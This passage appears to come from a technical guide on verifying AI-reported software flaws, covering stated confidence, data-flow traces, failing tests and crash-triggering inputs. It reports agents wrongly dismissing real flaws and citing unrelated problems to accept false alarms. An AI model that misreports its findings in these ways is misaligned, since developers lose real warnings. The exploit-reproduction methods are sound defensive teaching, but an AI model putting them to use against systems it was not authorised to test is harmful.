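Confidence that discriminates well can help a team decide what to check first, even if the numbers are too high. Suppose the team has time to check only 50 of the 100 warnings in the table. It finds 30 real flaws if it starts with the high band, compared with 23 or 24 on average if it picks warnings at random.

Ranking warnings by stated confidence works less well when many have the same score, and it is impossible when the assistant answers "high" every time. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that models use few distinct values when they state their confidence, which leaves many ties. Weighting the digits of each stated score by their token probabilities gave a better ranking.

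Using confidence to discard warnings is riskier than using it to sort them. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner that treats findings with a score of at least 0.92 as needing immediate action and suppresses those below 0.30 as likely false alarms. The same cut-off would hide the table's low band if all its scores were below 30%, and the team would not see the five real flaws in that band.

*Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 on 1,411 genuine flaws from a standard collection of test programs. The agent dismissed 22% of them as false alarms, but the rate differed greatly by type of flaw. It dismissed about 1% of the SQL injections and 77% of the weak cryptography cases. A team that let it close warnings automatically might have no trouble with the invoice search page but lose most of its genuine cryptography warnings. Calibration records are more useful if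 they separate types of flaw, although each type then has fewer cases.

### When a warning is worth checking

A developer should investigate a warning when the probability that it is right, multiplied by the loss from leaving the flaw in place, exceeds the cost of checking:

p × L > C

The probability p has to be the probability that the whole warning is right, meaning that the flaw exists, is reachable and would cause harm. The loss L is what the team expects to save by finding a real flaw now, and C includes the developer's time.

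Suppose a developer's time costs $80 an hour. Checking whether one business can download another's invoice takes half an hour, or $40, and a leak would cost the company $20,000. The check is worthwhile if the chance that the flaw is real is above 0.2%. The developer should therefore check even if the assistant calls the flaw unlikely, and the decision is the same whether the chance is 60% or 90%.

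Whether to investigate the attachment parser might be a closer decision. Suppose building a test setup would take two days, or $1,280, and the worst plausible result of the flaw is some failed uploads that would cost $1,800 to sort out. The developer should then investigate only if the warning is more than 71% likely to be right. An assistant's stated confidence of 90% would justify the work, but not if its warnings at that level are right only 60% of the time. Calibration matters most in cases like this, where checking costs nearly as much as the flaw would.

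The estimate of L can also be wrong. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) found that language models used for triage tended to recommend a more urgent response than the reference decision called for. If an assistant overstates both probability and severity, both errors inflate p × L.

An assistant can also change the decision by lowering C, the cost of checking. If it supplies a test for the parser that takes five minutes to run, checking costs less than $7, and the developer should run the test even if the probability of a flaw is only 1%. Sometimes fixing the code takes less time than investigating the warning. Switching the search page to a parameterised query may take ten minutes and is good practice anyway, so the developer might as well do it without checking whether the old query was exploitable. This is only sensible if the developer understands the change, because a fix for a misdiagnosed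 flaw can create a new one.

### How readers interpret a hedge

Readers interpret the same hedged sentence quite differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes examples that five people rated for certainty from 0 to 100. A sentence with "it might have been" received ratings from 45 to 65, while one with "I'm positive" received 85 to 95. The sentences were about facts such as dates and places, and a few examples can't establish what each phrase means. But if a team investigates any warning it reads as more than 60% certain, wording like the first sentence's would lead its members to different decisions. A number avoids this problem, although it may suggest more precision than the assistant has.

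The wrong level of confidence can also lead people to accept wrong answers. The main finding of *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) is its title. Adding reasons to a confident claim doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) review experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Explanations increased over-reliance in some experiments and reduced it in others, where checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. A fluent account of a missing ownership check could therefore make a developer too trusting, while one that points to the three lines to read might make the developer more careful. Nobody in those experiments judged security warnings as part of a software job, so the effect on developers could differ.

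A developer's own confidence may not be a good guide to how much they have checked. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed about 460 people who use AI tools for scientific programming. Respondents' confidence in their evaluation of the code was unrelated to the number of checking methods they reported. The survey didn't measure how well they applied those methods, but a developer's "I've looked at it" may deserve some of the same caution as an assistant's "confirmed".

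Sometimes the reader is another model. Liu and Gao gave models notes about C and C++ functions that supposedly came from an analysis tool. False assurances that a safety check was present reduced detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Asking a model to verify each note separately, and showing it which notes had failed, recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model. The gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant. When one model passes its conclusions to another, an unfounded assurance of safety may therefore do more damage than an unfounded warning.

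### What hedging does well

A hedged warning is quick to give. The assistant working on the spreadsheet button can say in one sentence that the invoice download seems to lack an ownership check, and the developer may know at once whether the check is missing. Building a test first would delay the work the developer asked for and might take longer than asking the developer.

A hedged warning can also cover flaws the assistant can't demonstrate, such as an encryption key that is too short. If the assistant doesn't know which colleagues may see each other's invoices, a test would only check the code against the assistant's guess about the rule. Even for flaws an assistant can in principle trigger, strictly requiring proof would suppress many correct warnings, as the failed tests in Kanchi and colleagues' study suggest.

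The most useful hedge tells the developer what the assistant did not check. For the invoice download, the assistant could write, "I found no ownership check in this function or the code that calls it. I have not seen the gateway configuration, which might add one." This is more helpful than "70% confident" because the developer knows which file to open and can prove the assistant wrong. The warning is still the assistant's own account of its work, but the developer can verify the part about the code by reading those functions.

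A report that no vulnerabilities were found should include the same kind of detail. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested 50 models ten times on each of 50 known vulnerabilities. The researchers chose vulnerabilities that models detect on some runs and miss on others, and even the strongest model would find only about 27 of the 50 in a single pass, on average. If an assistant says "I read the upload code once and found no problem" instead of "no vulnerabilities found", the developer has a reason to run the check again.

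## Tracing data from an attacker's input to the harmful operation

For flaws such as SQL injection, an assistant can replace "probably vulnerable" with a traced data flow, a list of places in the code that a developer can check. It starts where the attacker's input enters the program (the source) and follows the value through every assignment that copies or changes it and every function call that passes it on, until it reaches the harmful operation (the sink). Along the way, it notes each step that might reject the value or make it safe. It can also work backwards from the sink, which is often quicker in a program with hundreds of inputs and only a few database calls.

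### The search page, line by line

Suppose the invoicing service runs on Python. The text that a user types into the search box takes these steps:

| Step | File and line | Code | What happens to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (source) | `routes/search.py:14` | `name = request.args["customer"]` | It arrives from the browser |
| 2 | `routes/search.py:15` | `name = name.strip()` | It loses any spaces at either end |
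| 3 | `routes/search.py:16` | `if len(name) > 80: return error()` | It continues if it has 80 characters or fewer |
| 4 | `routes/search.py:19` | `find_invoices(account, name)` | It goes to a function in another file |
| 5 | `invoices/queries.py:41` | `def find_invoices(account, customer):` | It gets a new name, `customer` |
| 6 | `invoices/queries.py:46` | `sql = start + "'" + customer + "'"` | It becomes part of the database query |
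| 7 (sink) | `invoices/queries.py:47` | `db.execute(sql)` | The database runs the query |

The variable `start` holds the beginning of the query, including the account number. The service takes that number from the user's login session, so the searcher can't choose it and it doesn't need a separate trace.

The input could have become safe at step 2 or step 3. O'Reilly gets through both, because it is under 80 characters and removing spaces leaves its apostrophe in place. If line 15 had converted the text to a whole number, the chain would have ended there, because a number can't contain an apostrophe. The assistant also has to consider what a step makes the text safe for. Some functions that prepare text for display on a web page don't change apostrophes, so they wouldn't protect the database.

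A developer who doubts one link can go straight to that line, and a single broken link is enough to reject the path. Invented steps are also easy to catch, because anyone can open `queries.py` and see whether line 46 exists. By contrast, curl's maintainers had to try to reproduce a crash to find out that a debugger session was made up. The assistant should say which version of the code it read, since an edit near the top of a file can shift every line number below it.

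### How analysis tools find the path

Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, can search for such paths automatically. They usually use taint analysis, which *WhyFlow* (Yetiştiren, Kang and Kim, 2025) describes as marking data from untrusted sources as "tainted" and monitoring how it spreads. On the search page, line 14 taints `name`. The result of `strip()` is also tainted because it comes from a tainted value, and the mark then passes to `customer` and `sql` in turn. The tool issues a warning when a tainted value reaches a sink. Sanitizers, which are functions that clean or encode the data, remove the mark.

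GitHub's analysis tool, CodeQL, first converts the code into a database that records the program's structure and how its values depend on each other. A security rule is a query that searches this database for a path from a source to a sink. Because analysing every outside library is usually impossible, the tool relies on simplified models of what library functions do with data. If a model wrongly described `strip()` as a sanitizer, the tool would miss the injection, and if a model didn't mark a genuine sanitizer as one, the tool would report a flaw that isn't there.

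Many tools can write their results in a shared file format called SARIF, which the standards body OASIS publishes as *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0* (2019). A warning in a SARIF file can have a `codeFlows` field, which holds one or more paths. Each path has a `threadFlows` list, with an entry for each thread of execution, and each entry lists code locations in order. The first step on the search page would look like this:

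```json
"codeFlows": [{ "threadFlows": [{ "locations": [
  { "location": {
      "physicalLocation": {
        "artifactLocation": { "uri": "routes/search.py" },
        "region": { "startLine": 14 } },
      "message": { "text": "customer name arrives from the browser" } } }
] }] }]
```

According to GitHub's *About SARIF output*, CodeQL fills in this field only for rules that search for paths. By default, it also merges results that have the same message and location, so one warning can contain several paths. A developer who finds a check on the first path still has to look at the others to disprove the warning.

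The developer also has to spot any checks on the path, because CodeQL gives the location of each step but has no separate field showing whether the step makes the data safer. In a 2018 discussion on OASIS's mailing list, a participant pointed out that data passing through a sanitizer would presumably not trigger a warning. Any sanitizer on a reported path is therefore probably one the tool didn't recognise.

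### What an assistant can add

A tool recognises only the sources, sinks and sanitizers in its rules and models. If the invoicing team had written a `run_report()` function that sends text to the database through an unusual library, a tool might have no rule for it and report nothing. An assistant could read the function or its documentation and recognise it as a sink. Lin (2025), in *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis*, combines the two approaches. A language model labels a project's functions as sources, sinks or neither, and a conventional analyser then searches for paths from sources to sinks.

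An assistant can also read files that a tool ignores. One warning in *Sifting the Noise* concerned a program that named a weak encryption setting as its fallback. An agent opened the configuration file, found that the program used a different setting, and rejected the warning. *Sifting the Noise* examined 256 false alarms that Claude Sonnet 4 accepted as real after a single prompt but rejected when it could explore the code as an agent. In about half of them, the agent opened at least one file besides the test program.

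### Where a trace goes wrong

A check that rejects bad input without changing good input is easy to miss. Suppose the web framework's settings file allows only letters and spaces in `customer`, and the framework refuses any other request before line 14 runs. All seven steps in the table would still be accurate, but no apostrophe could reach the database. Agents can also overlook protection much closer to the sink. In four of the test programs in *Sifting the Noise*, two agents warned that an attacker could insert a script into a web page. They had noticed the functions that format and output text, but missed that the program had already made the text safe for display.

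A trace can also follow a path that no execution can take. One of the test programs puts a cookie's value into a database query only if (7 × 18) + 106 is 200 or less. The sum is 232, so the program always uses fixed text instead. Another program stores the user's text and a safe value in one lookup table under different keys, then retrieves only the safe value. CodeQL and a second scanner, Semgrep, both warned about this program because they didn't track which key held which value.

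Object-oriented programs make it harder to tell which code a call will run, because a subclass can override a method with its own version. If the live service used a subclass whose `find_invoices` sent a parameterised query, a trace through the ordinary `find_invoices` would list the wrong lines. Some tools include every candidate. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that matches an indirect call to every function that takes and returns the same types of data. This makes the system less likely to miss a real path, but it also adds paths that never occur. Even when a path is real, it may be hard to tell whether a test input follows it. In one of the paper's examples, the flaw is in code for one type of processor, but an agent's test inputs can run the code for another type. The agent can correct this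 only after it sees a record of which lines ran.

The supposed source may also be harmless. In another test program, a value seems to come from the user's request, but the helper function that supplies it always returns the word "bar". The opposite mistake is to trust everything that comes from the service's own database. If a customer typed a name into a form last month, that name is still user input when another page reads it from the database today.

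### What a correct trace leaves open

A correct trace of the search page strongly supports the claim that the flaw exists, because the flaw is the placing of unchecked outside text into a query. The trace also supports reachability, since the path starts at a page that customers can request, but it doesn't establish the live service's settings or the claim about harm. The developer still has no input that triggers the fault. Kanchi and colleagues' agent failed to produce such an input for nearly half of its correct paths.

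Traces are less informative when the flaw is a missing check. For the invoice download, the trace would run from the invoice number in the web address to the query that fetches the invoice. A secure version would have the same path with an ownership check somewhere along it. The assistant therefore has to list the places where it looked for the check, as well as the steps in the trace. A weak encryption setting may have no outside input to trace.

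### Agents that filter warnings

*Sifting the Noise* also measured how many of the scanners' false alarms agents could remove. The researchers ran three agent systems on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5. Their largest test used 2,740 small Java programs from a benchmark by the security organisation OWASP, and 1,325 of these did not have the flaw being tested for. Of these safe programs, 98.3% had been flagged by at least one of four scanners. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, reduced that to 6.3%.

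The 98.3% counts a false alarm from any of the four scanners, so the improvement looks larger than many teams would see. CodeQL alone flagged 68.2% of the safe programs. Claude Sonnet 4 also reduced the rate to 23.0% with a single prompt, so the agent's ability to explore the code accounts for only part of the reduction.

This agent wrongly dismissed 22% of the real flaws overall. It dismissed less than 3% in each of five injection categories, where the main question is whether input reaches a sink unchecked. But it dismissed half of the cookies that lacked a security setting and 84.5% of the weak hash functions. The danger of a weak hash function depends on its purpose, as with Phoenix's use of MD5, and a data-flow path may not reveal that purpose.

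The trade-off was starker on 50 CodeQL warnings from real Java projects. These are the results for one agent system, OpenHands, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Model | False alarms dismissed | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |

The paper's headline result, that agents can identify up to 93.3% of false alarms in real projects, comes from GPT-5 identifying 28 out of 30. A team that relied on this combination would also have lost two thirds of its real findings. The sample is small, and one researcher decided most of the correct answers, but the gap is too large to ignore.

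A third test used 50 warnings about C and C++ projects whose fixes came after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended. SWE-agent dismissed 21 of the 22 false alarms and only one of the 28 real findings. With a single prompt, the model dismissed eight of the false alarms, and it did no better when given the files that the agent had opened. Following the code step by step apparently mattered more than having those files. However, at least 12 of the false alarms were about variables that the program supposedly never used. An agent can refute such a warning by finding one use of the variable, which is much easier than tracing an attacker's input through a program.

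Exploring the code sometimes made DeepSeek Chat worse at judging warnings. As an agent, it accepted 145 false alarms that it had correctly rejected when given a single prompt. In one case, it had recognised from the single prompt that a program made the user's text safe for display. As an agent, it accepted the warning anyway, citing some missing cookie settings and an error message that revealed internal details. These may be worth fixing, but they don't complete the path in the original warning. An assistant that finds a second problem should report it separately, with its own evidence.

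### Whether seeing the path helps developers

The closest recent experiment compares two ways of showing a path, so it doesn't measure how much showing a path helps compared with showing none. Yetiştiren and colleagues gave 12 people, 11 of them students, questions about CodeQL's warnings for a large Java project. Each person used both CodeQL's own display, which lists the steps of each path, and WhyFlow, which draws many paths as a coloured graph and answers questions such as why data can get from one point to another. On average, they completed 71% of the questions with the list and 92% with the graph. They also found the graph less mentally demanding and were about twice as confident when using it.

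The list worked well for a single path. Ten of the 12 people named a library function that let the data through when using the list, and all 12 did when using the graph. They had much more trouble working out which sinks would become unreachable if a particular library function made the data safe. Only one person answered correctly with the list, and five did with the graph. Most people got this question wrong even with the graph, which is a reason for some caution about their higher confidence.

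Lin reports that 12 professional developers took 29.1 seconds to judge each warning with the new system and 42.3 seconds with an ordinary analyser. The system also filters out likely false alarms, so the time saved may not be due to the path. The paper gives few details of the study and doesn't report whether the developers judged the warnings correctly.

Long traces may put developers off. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a research survey, cites a study of 30 open-source Java projects in which developers never addressed 56% of scanner warnings. They dismissed more warnings from tools whose descriptions were complex or hard to act on, although those tools may also have been less accurate. One path in the WhyFlow experiment passed through 21 library calls, and few developers would want to read about all of them before learning what was wrong. For the search page, it's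 probably enough to show lines 14, 46 and 47 first, with the other four steps underneath for anyone who wants to check them.

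## Reproducing the flaw with a failing test or a triggering input

A developer can use a traced data flow to predict how a program will misbehave, then run a failing test or a reproducing input to see the misbehaviour directly. A test compares the program's behaviour with a written security rule, so it suits flaws like the one in the invoice download, where nothing crashes and every page looks normal. A reproducing input usually relies on a crash or a runtime checker's report to reveal the flaw, so it suits memory errors like the one in the attachment parser.

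### A failing test for the invoice download

The assistant first states the security rule precisely enough to test whether the service follows it: users may download an invoice only if it belongs to their own business. Showing the developer this rule before writing any code is useful because the developer may know of an exception, such as an accountant who works for several businesses.

The test should then request the same web address that a customer's browser would. Calling the Python function that fetches invoices would be simpler, but it would skip the login and any other protection that the service applies to web requests. The test also needs two ordinary customers from different businesses, one to act as the attacker and one to own the invoice. The attacker shouldn't be an administrator, since administrators may have permission to see every invoice.

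In the test below, the helper `app` starts a private copy of the service with an empty database, and the helpers `make_user` and `make_invoice` add records to it. Invoices download as plain text to keep the example short.

```python
# tests/test_invoice_access.py

def log_in(app, user):
    browser = app.test_client()
    browser.post("/login", data={"email": user.email, "password": "test-only"})
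    return browser

def test_business_cannot_download_anothers_invoice(app, make_user, make_invoice):
    # Two ordinary customers, and one invoice that belongs to B
    user_a = make_user("a@example.test", business="Ashdown Bakery")
    user_b = make_user("b@example.test", business="Birch Plumbing")
    invoice = make_invoice(business="Birch Plumbing", note="ONLY-FOR-B")
    address = f"/invoices/{invoice.number}/download"

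    # B can download it
    reply_b = log_in(app, user_b).get(address)
    assert reply_b.status_code == 200
    assert "ONLY-FOR-B" in reply_b.text

    # A requests the same address, and the service must refuse
    reply_a = log_in(app, user_a).get(address)
    assert "ONLY-FOR-B" not in reply_a.text
    assert reply_a.status_code in (403, 404)
```

The phrase "ONLY-FOR-B" appears nowhere else in the test database, so if it appears in the response to A, A has received B's invoice. The last line accepts either 403 (access denied) or 404 (not found) as a refusal. Some services return 404 because it doesn't confirm that the invoice exists.

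On the current code, B's download works and the test then fails with a message like this:

```
    assert "ONLY-FOR-B" not in reply_a.text
E   AssertionError: assert 'ONLY-FOR-B' not in 'Invoice 1\nBirch Plumbing\nONLY-FOR-B\n'
```

The developer should check which line failed. Here, the failed line shows that A's reply contained the text of B's invoice. If A's login had gone wrong, the test might have failed on its last line instead, which would prove nothing about invoices.

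The repair adds the missing condition to the query:

```python
# before
invoice = Invoice.query.filter_by(number=number).first_or_404()

# after
invoice = Invoice.query.filter_by(
    number=number, business=current_user.business).first_or_404()
```

The assistant now runs the same test on the corrected code as a control. The test should pass. If it still fails, either the repair doesn't work or the test was failing for some other reason. B's half of the test would catch a repair that stopped A by blocking every download, including B's.

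After the control run, the team can keep the test in its regular suite as a regression test, which runs whenever someone changes the code. If a developer later rewrites the query and leaves out the condition, the test will fail again. Unlike a confidence level or a trace, the test remains useful after the team has fixed the flaw.

### A triggering file for the attachment parser

The attachment parser is a small C library, and C doesn't check whether a program reads past the end of a buffer. These are the suspicious lines:

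```c
/* attach/parser.c */
88   uint32_t length = read_u32(data);     /* the length the file claims */
89   char *copy = malloc(length);
90   memcpy(copy, data + 4, length);       /* copies that many bytes */
```

If line 90 reads too far, the program may carry on as if nothing had happened, so the assistant first needs a build that notices. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, explain how runtime checkers do this. The compiler inserts checks at potentially unsafe places, such as memory operations. For AddressSanitizer, the developer only has to add an option when compiling:

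```
clang -g -fsanitize=address attach/parser.c tools/parse_file.c -o parse_file
```

The `-g` option keeps file names and line numbers, which make the report much easier to read. `parse_file.c` is a short program that loads one file and passes it to the parser.

The assistant then searches for an input that triggers the fault. Here it can work one out from the code, since any file that declares more bytes than it contains should work. With complicated formats, starting from a valid sample and changing one field often helps, because the program still accepts the rest of the file. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to trigger a flaw in the code for reading an image format. The agent found a sample image among the project's test files, studied its bytes and built a file with a valid signature and one section that was too short. This file didn't trigger the flaw, but when the agent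 added a single zero byte, AddressSanitizer reported a read past the end of a buffer. If the assistant can't work out an input from the code or a sample, a fuzzer can try large numbers of variations.

The first file that works may be much larger than necessary. Suppose the assistant took a 40-kilobyte delivery note and raised its stated length. It can shrink the file by cutting out a piece, running the parser again and keeping the cut only if the same error appears. For this parser, 12 bytes are enough. The first four contain the number 64, and the other eight spell "delivery". AddressSanitizer's report, slightly shortened, would look like this:

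```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow on address 0x502000000c1c
READ of size 64 at 0x502000000c1c thread T0
    #0 __asan_memcpy
    #1 parse_attachment   attach/parser.c:90
    #2 main               tools/parse_file.c:21
0x502000000c1c is located 0 bytes after 12-byte region
allocated by thread T0 here:
    #0 malloc
    #1 read_file          tools/parse_file.c:14
```

The first line names the type of error. The heap is memory that a program requests while it runs, and "overflow" means the program went past the end of a block. The second line shows that the program was reading 64 bytes. A write would usually be more worrying, because it can change other data. The numbered lines list the function calls that led to the error, with the most recent first. Number 0 belongs to the checker, so the developer should start at number 1, which is line 90 of the parser. The rest of the report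 shows that the first bad byte came immediately after a 12-byte block, which the program requested on line 14 of `parse_file.c` to hold the file.

The assistant should then repeat the run in a clean environment, such as a fresh container, because a single crash might have depended on chance or on a file left over from an earlier attempt. An input that works only half the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so ten straight successes are good evidence that it is more reliable than that. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes an agent system that automates this step by resubmitting each accepted input a few times and rejecting any crash that doesn't recur.

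Finally, the assistant records everything another person needs for the same result:

```
Code:      commit 4f2c9ab
Compiler:  clang 18.1.3, options -g -fsanitize=address
System:    Ubuntu 24.04, x86-64
Command:   ./parse_file short.bin
Input:     short.bin, 12 bytes: 00 00 00 40, then "delivery"
Result:    heap-buffer-overflow at parser.c:90 in 10 of 10 runs
Control:   no error in 10 of 10 runs after adding a length check before line 89
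```

These runs bypass the website. To find out whether a customer can cause the same error, the assistant can upload `short.bin` through the attachment page of a test copy of the service that uses the AddressSanitizer build.

The control run can also reveal an incomplete patch. When Wang and colleagues ran their agents' inputs on patched programs, they recorded 759 crashes. Some of the inputs had triggered a different flaw, while others led the researchers to 18 patches that had not fully fixed the original flaw.

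### Matching the evidence to the flaw

These are reasonable starting points for common types of flaw:

| Suspected flaw | Suitable evidence | Sign of the fault | Main setup work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing permission check | Failing test | One user receives another's data | Two accounts and a test database |
| SQL injection | Failing test | A search for O'Reilly causes a database error | A test database of the same type as the live one |
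| Memory error in C or C++ | Reproducing input | The runtime checker reports an error | A special build of the program |
| Input that makes the program very slow | Timed test | A slightly longer input takes far longer | A time limit that suits slow computers too |
| Error that depends on timing | Reproducing input with many repeats | The error appears in some runs | A way to control or vary the timing |
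| Short or outdated encryption key | Usually neither | The key's length or type in the code | None |

The assistant only needs to search for a name with an apostrophe, such as O'Reilly, to show that the search page treats a customer's text as part of the database instruction. It doesn't need to extract anyone's data.

Missing permission checks are hard to find with a fuzzer, because the service responds normally and runtime checkers can't detect that a user has opened someone else's invoice. An agent that reads the code can infer who should have access and write a test for it. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, uses this approach to compare models on 15 flaws that maintainers had fixed in Fider, a web application for collecting customer feedback. One critical flaw let someone reuse a key from one customer's site to take over another's. The agents had no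 internet access and could only read the code and write test scripts.

Tests can also expose faults that cause neither a crash nor a wrong answer. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports one in Firefox's JavaScript engine, where a mistake in the fast version of some code always forced the browser back to the slow version. The results were correct, so an ordinary test would have passed. Their system wrote a short program that timed the same operation on two numbers, one that triggered the mistake and one that didn't. The operation took 165 milliseconds on the first and 5 on the second. Without the second number as a control, a developer might have blamed a slow computer.

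### Mozilla's pipeline for Firefox

Mozilla's work in spring 2026 is the best-documented case of a large project requiring this kind of evidence from AI models. In Mozilla's earlier experiments, models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk code and reported suspected flaws, but they raised too many false alarms for Mozilla to use the method widely. The new system lets a model write a test case and run it in Firefox. If the suspected flaw doesn't appear, the model can revise or drop its theory.

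Mozilla built the system on its existing fuzzing infrastructure. Engineers first watched Claude Opus 4.6 work in a terminal and adjusted its instructions. They then ran many copies on temporary virtual machines, each searching one file for flaws. A wider pipeline removed duplicates and carried each finding through triage to a released fix. With this system in place, Mozilla could easily switch to Claude Mythos Preview when it became available.

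Claude Mythos Preview identified 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The moderate bugs had the same symptoms as the high-severity ones but were harder to trigger, so 96% of the 271 had the symptoms of a high-severity flaw. In curl's batch, only five of 45 findings were vulnerabilities. The difference is partly due to policy. Mozilla rates memory errors by their symptoms, so a test case can be almost enough to determine the rating, whereas curl's team works out what an attacker could do in practice.

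Some test cases were tiny, including one that used a table with more than 65,535 rows to trigger a bug that fuzzers had missed for years. Others needed elaborate preparation, such as simulating a malicious DNS server. To trigger a bug in the colour picker, the model had to change Firefox's code to imitate a user choosing a colour. For attacks that assume a web page's sandboxed process is already compromised, Mozilla lets the model change only the Firefox code that runs inside that process, because changes elsewhere could remove the protection the model is supposed to get past.

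Mozilla credits both the new system and better models, but its account doesn't separate their effects. It also doesn't give the number of suspicions the models dropped because they couldn't reproduce them, or how many of those were real. Mozilla says it has not found all the remaining bugs. In November 2026, OpenAI said its newest security model had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Developers may have introduced some of these since the spring.

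### How often agents succeed

Benchmarks give a better idea of how often agents fail. CyberGym contains 1,507 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz found in 188 open-source projects. In the main task, the agent receives a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, and the source code from just before the repair. It must produce a file that crashes the old version under a runtime checker but not the repaired version, so the scoring includes a control run. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), the agent can submit trial files and learn from the results before marking one as final.

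Reproducing flaws was very difficult for agents when Wang and colleagues published the benchmark in 2025. The highest success rate was 22.0%, from GPT-5 with extended reasoning on a random sample of 300 tasks. Agents had particular trouble with long inputs. In two thirds of the tasks, the known triggering file was longer than 100 bytes, and two of the models succeeded on only about 10% of these. Some agents kept trying variations until they ran out of steps, and OpenAI's o4-mini often stopped to ask the user for confirmation.

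Scores rose quickly. Tech Jacks Solutions cites Anthropic's figure of 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. By June, OpenAI was claiming 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and listing Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*. Tech Jacks Solutions warns against comparing results from the full set with results from the sample, which is sensible for small differences. But chance variation in a random sample of 300 could explain only a few points of the rise from 22% to more than 80%.

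The companies ran these later tests themselves, and newer models may have seen some of the answers because all the flaws in CyberGym were public by April 2025. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in models' results on flaws disclosed before and after their training data ended, but they tested only models from 2025 or earlier. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst adds that the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark.

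The main task is also easier in one way than an assistant's usual job, because every description refers to a real flaw. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only the source code, its success rate fell from about 9% to 3.5%. An assistant that has noticed a suspicious line is between these two conditions, because it knows where to look but the flaw may not exist. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) addresses part of this problem with 920 vulnerabilities that the agent has to find, trigger and fix.

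### Combining agents with program analysis

Agents can waste many attempts on files that a program rejects long before it reaches the flaw. PAGENT, a system that Desai and colleagues published in April 2026, is designed to prevent this. It gives the agent information on how to reach a suspicious line and how close each attempt came.

PAGENT starts with the source code and the location of a suspected flaw. A conventional analysis tool finds the functions the program could call from its public entry points and discards the rest. It then applies rules for 12 types of flaw, including buffer overflows and division by zero. The agent receives the chain of function calls that leads to the suspicious line, along with the safety condition its input has to break. For a buffer, the condition might be that the position of each read must lie between zero and the buffer's size.

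The agent writes a file, and PAGENT runs it on a build with a suitable runtime checker. If the program doesn't crash, the agent gets the length of the run, the entry point used and the share of each function that was executed. A very short run suggests that the program rejected the file at an early check. In one case, only 10% of a function had run. The agent concluded that the program had stopped reading early, and found a misplaced end marker in its file.

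Desai and colleagues tested PAGENT on 203 flaws from CyberGym. With the inexpensive model DeepSeek 3.2, it triggered 130 (64%). An ordinary agent with GPT-5 triggered 56, even though it had a written description of each flaw and a record of the function calls leading to the crash. Just over half of the flaws came from GNU Binutils, a collection of programming tools, where PAGENT triggered 64 and the GPT-5 agent 19. On the other 98 flaws, PAGENT's lead was smaller, at 66 to 37. Without feedback from each run, PAGENT triggered 42% fewer flaws.

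PAGENT's success rate might be lower under CyberGym's rules, because Desai and colleagues generally counted a crash as a success even if the repaired program crashed too. PAGENT also found 32 flaws that were still present after the repair. The comparison with GPT-5 is out of date. Ordinary agents with the best 2026 models already score above 80% on the full benchmark, so program analysis may help them less. It could still be useful to a team that can't send its code to an outside company and has to run a weaker model on its own computers.

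*PoCGen* (Simsek, Eghbali and Pradel, 2025) applies a similar idea to JavaScript packages from npm, a public collection of reusable code. It starts from an informal vulnerability report. A language model identifies the type of flaw and the function an attacker would call. CodeQL then looks for a path from that function to a harmful operation, and the model writes a short program to trigger the flaw. If the program fails, PoCGen sends the model error messages, the values of variables or a list of the lines that ran.

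PoCGen also uses harmless markers to recognise success safely. If the flaw lets an attacker run commands, the generated program must run a special command that only writes a marker file. If the flaw exposes files outside a permitted folder, the program must reach a harmless file that PoCGen has placed outside that folder. These markers serve the same purpose as "ONLY-FOR-B" in the invoice test. Because the generated program could cause the effect itself, PoCGen also checks that the vulnerable function was running when the effect occurred.

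PoCGen succeeded on an average of 395 of 560 known flaws, or 71%. Without the traced path and the tools that depend on it, the system succeeded on only 115. Feedback mattered here too, since only 27% of the successful programs worked on the first attempt. PoCGen also succeeded on 76 of 126 flaws from reports that appeared after its model's training data ended. Simsek and colleagues excluded reports that required a special server or another complex environment, so the rate for all recent reports would probably be lower.

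FaultLine, which Nitin, Ray and Moghaddam released in 2025, relies on a language model for the whole analysis. According to Desai and colleagues, the agent traces input from source to sink, works out the conditions the input must satisfy along the way, then writes and repairs a proof of concept. Zhao and colleagues report that it handles four types of flaw in Python and Java. Desai and colleagues argue that its results are less precise because no conventional tool checks the model's reasoning.

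Even a strong generator needs enough information about the flaw. *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports an 8% success rate for web applications when the model had only a written description. The rate was 68–72% in a fuller setup where people still supplied some of the feedback by hand.

### Testing reports that may be false

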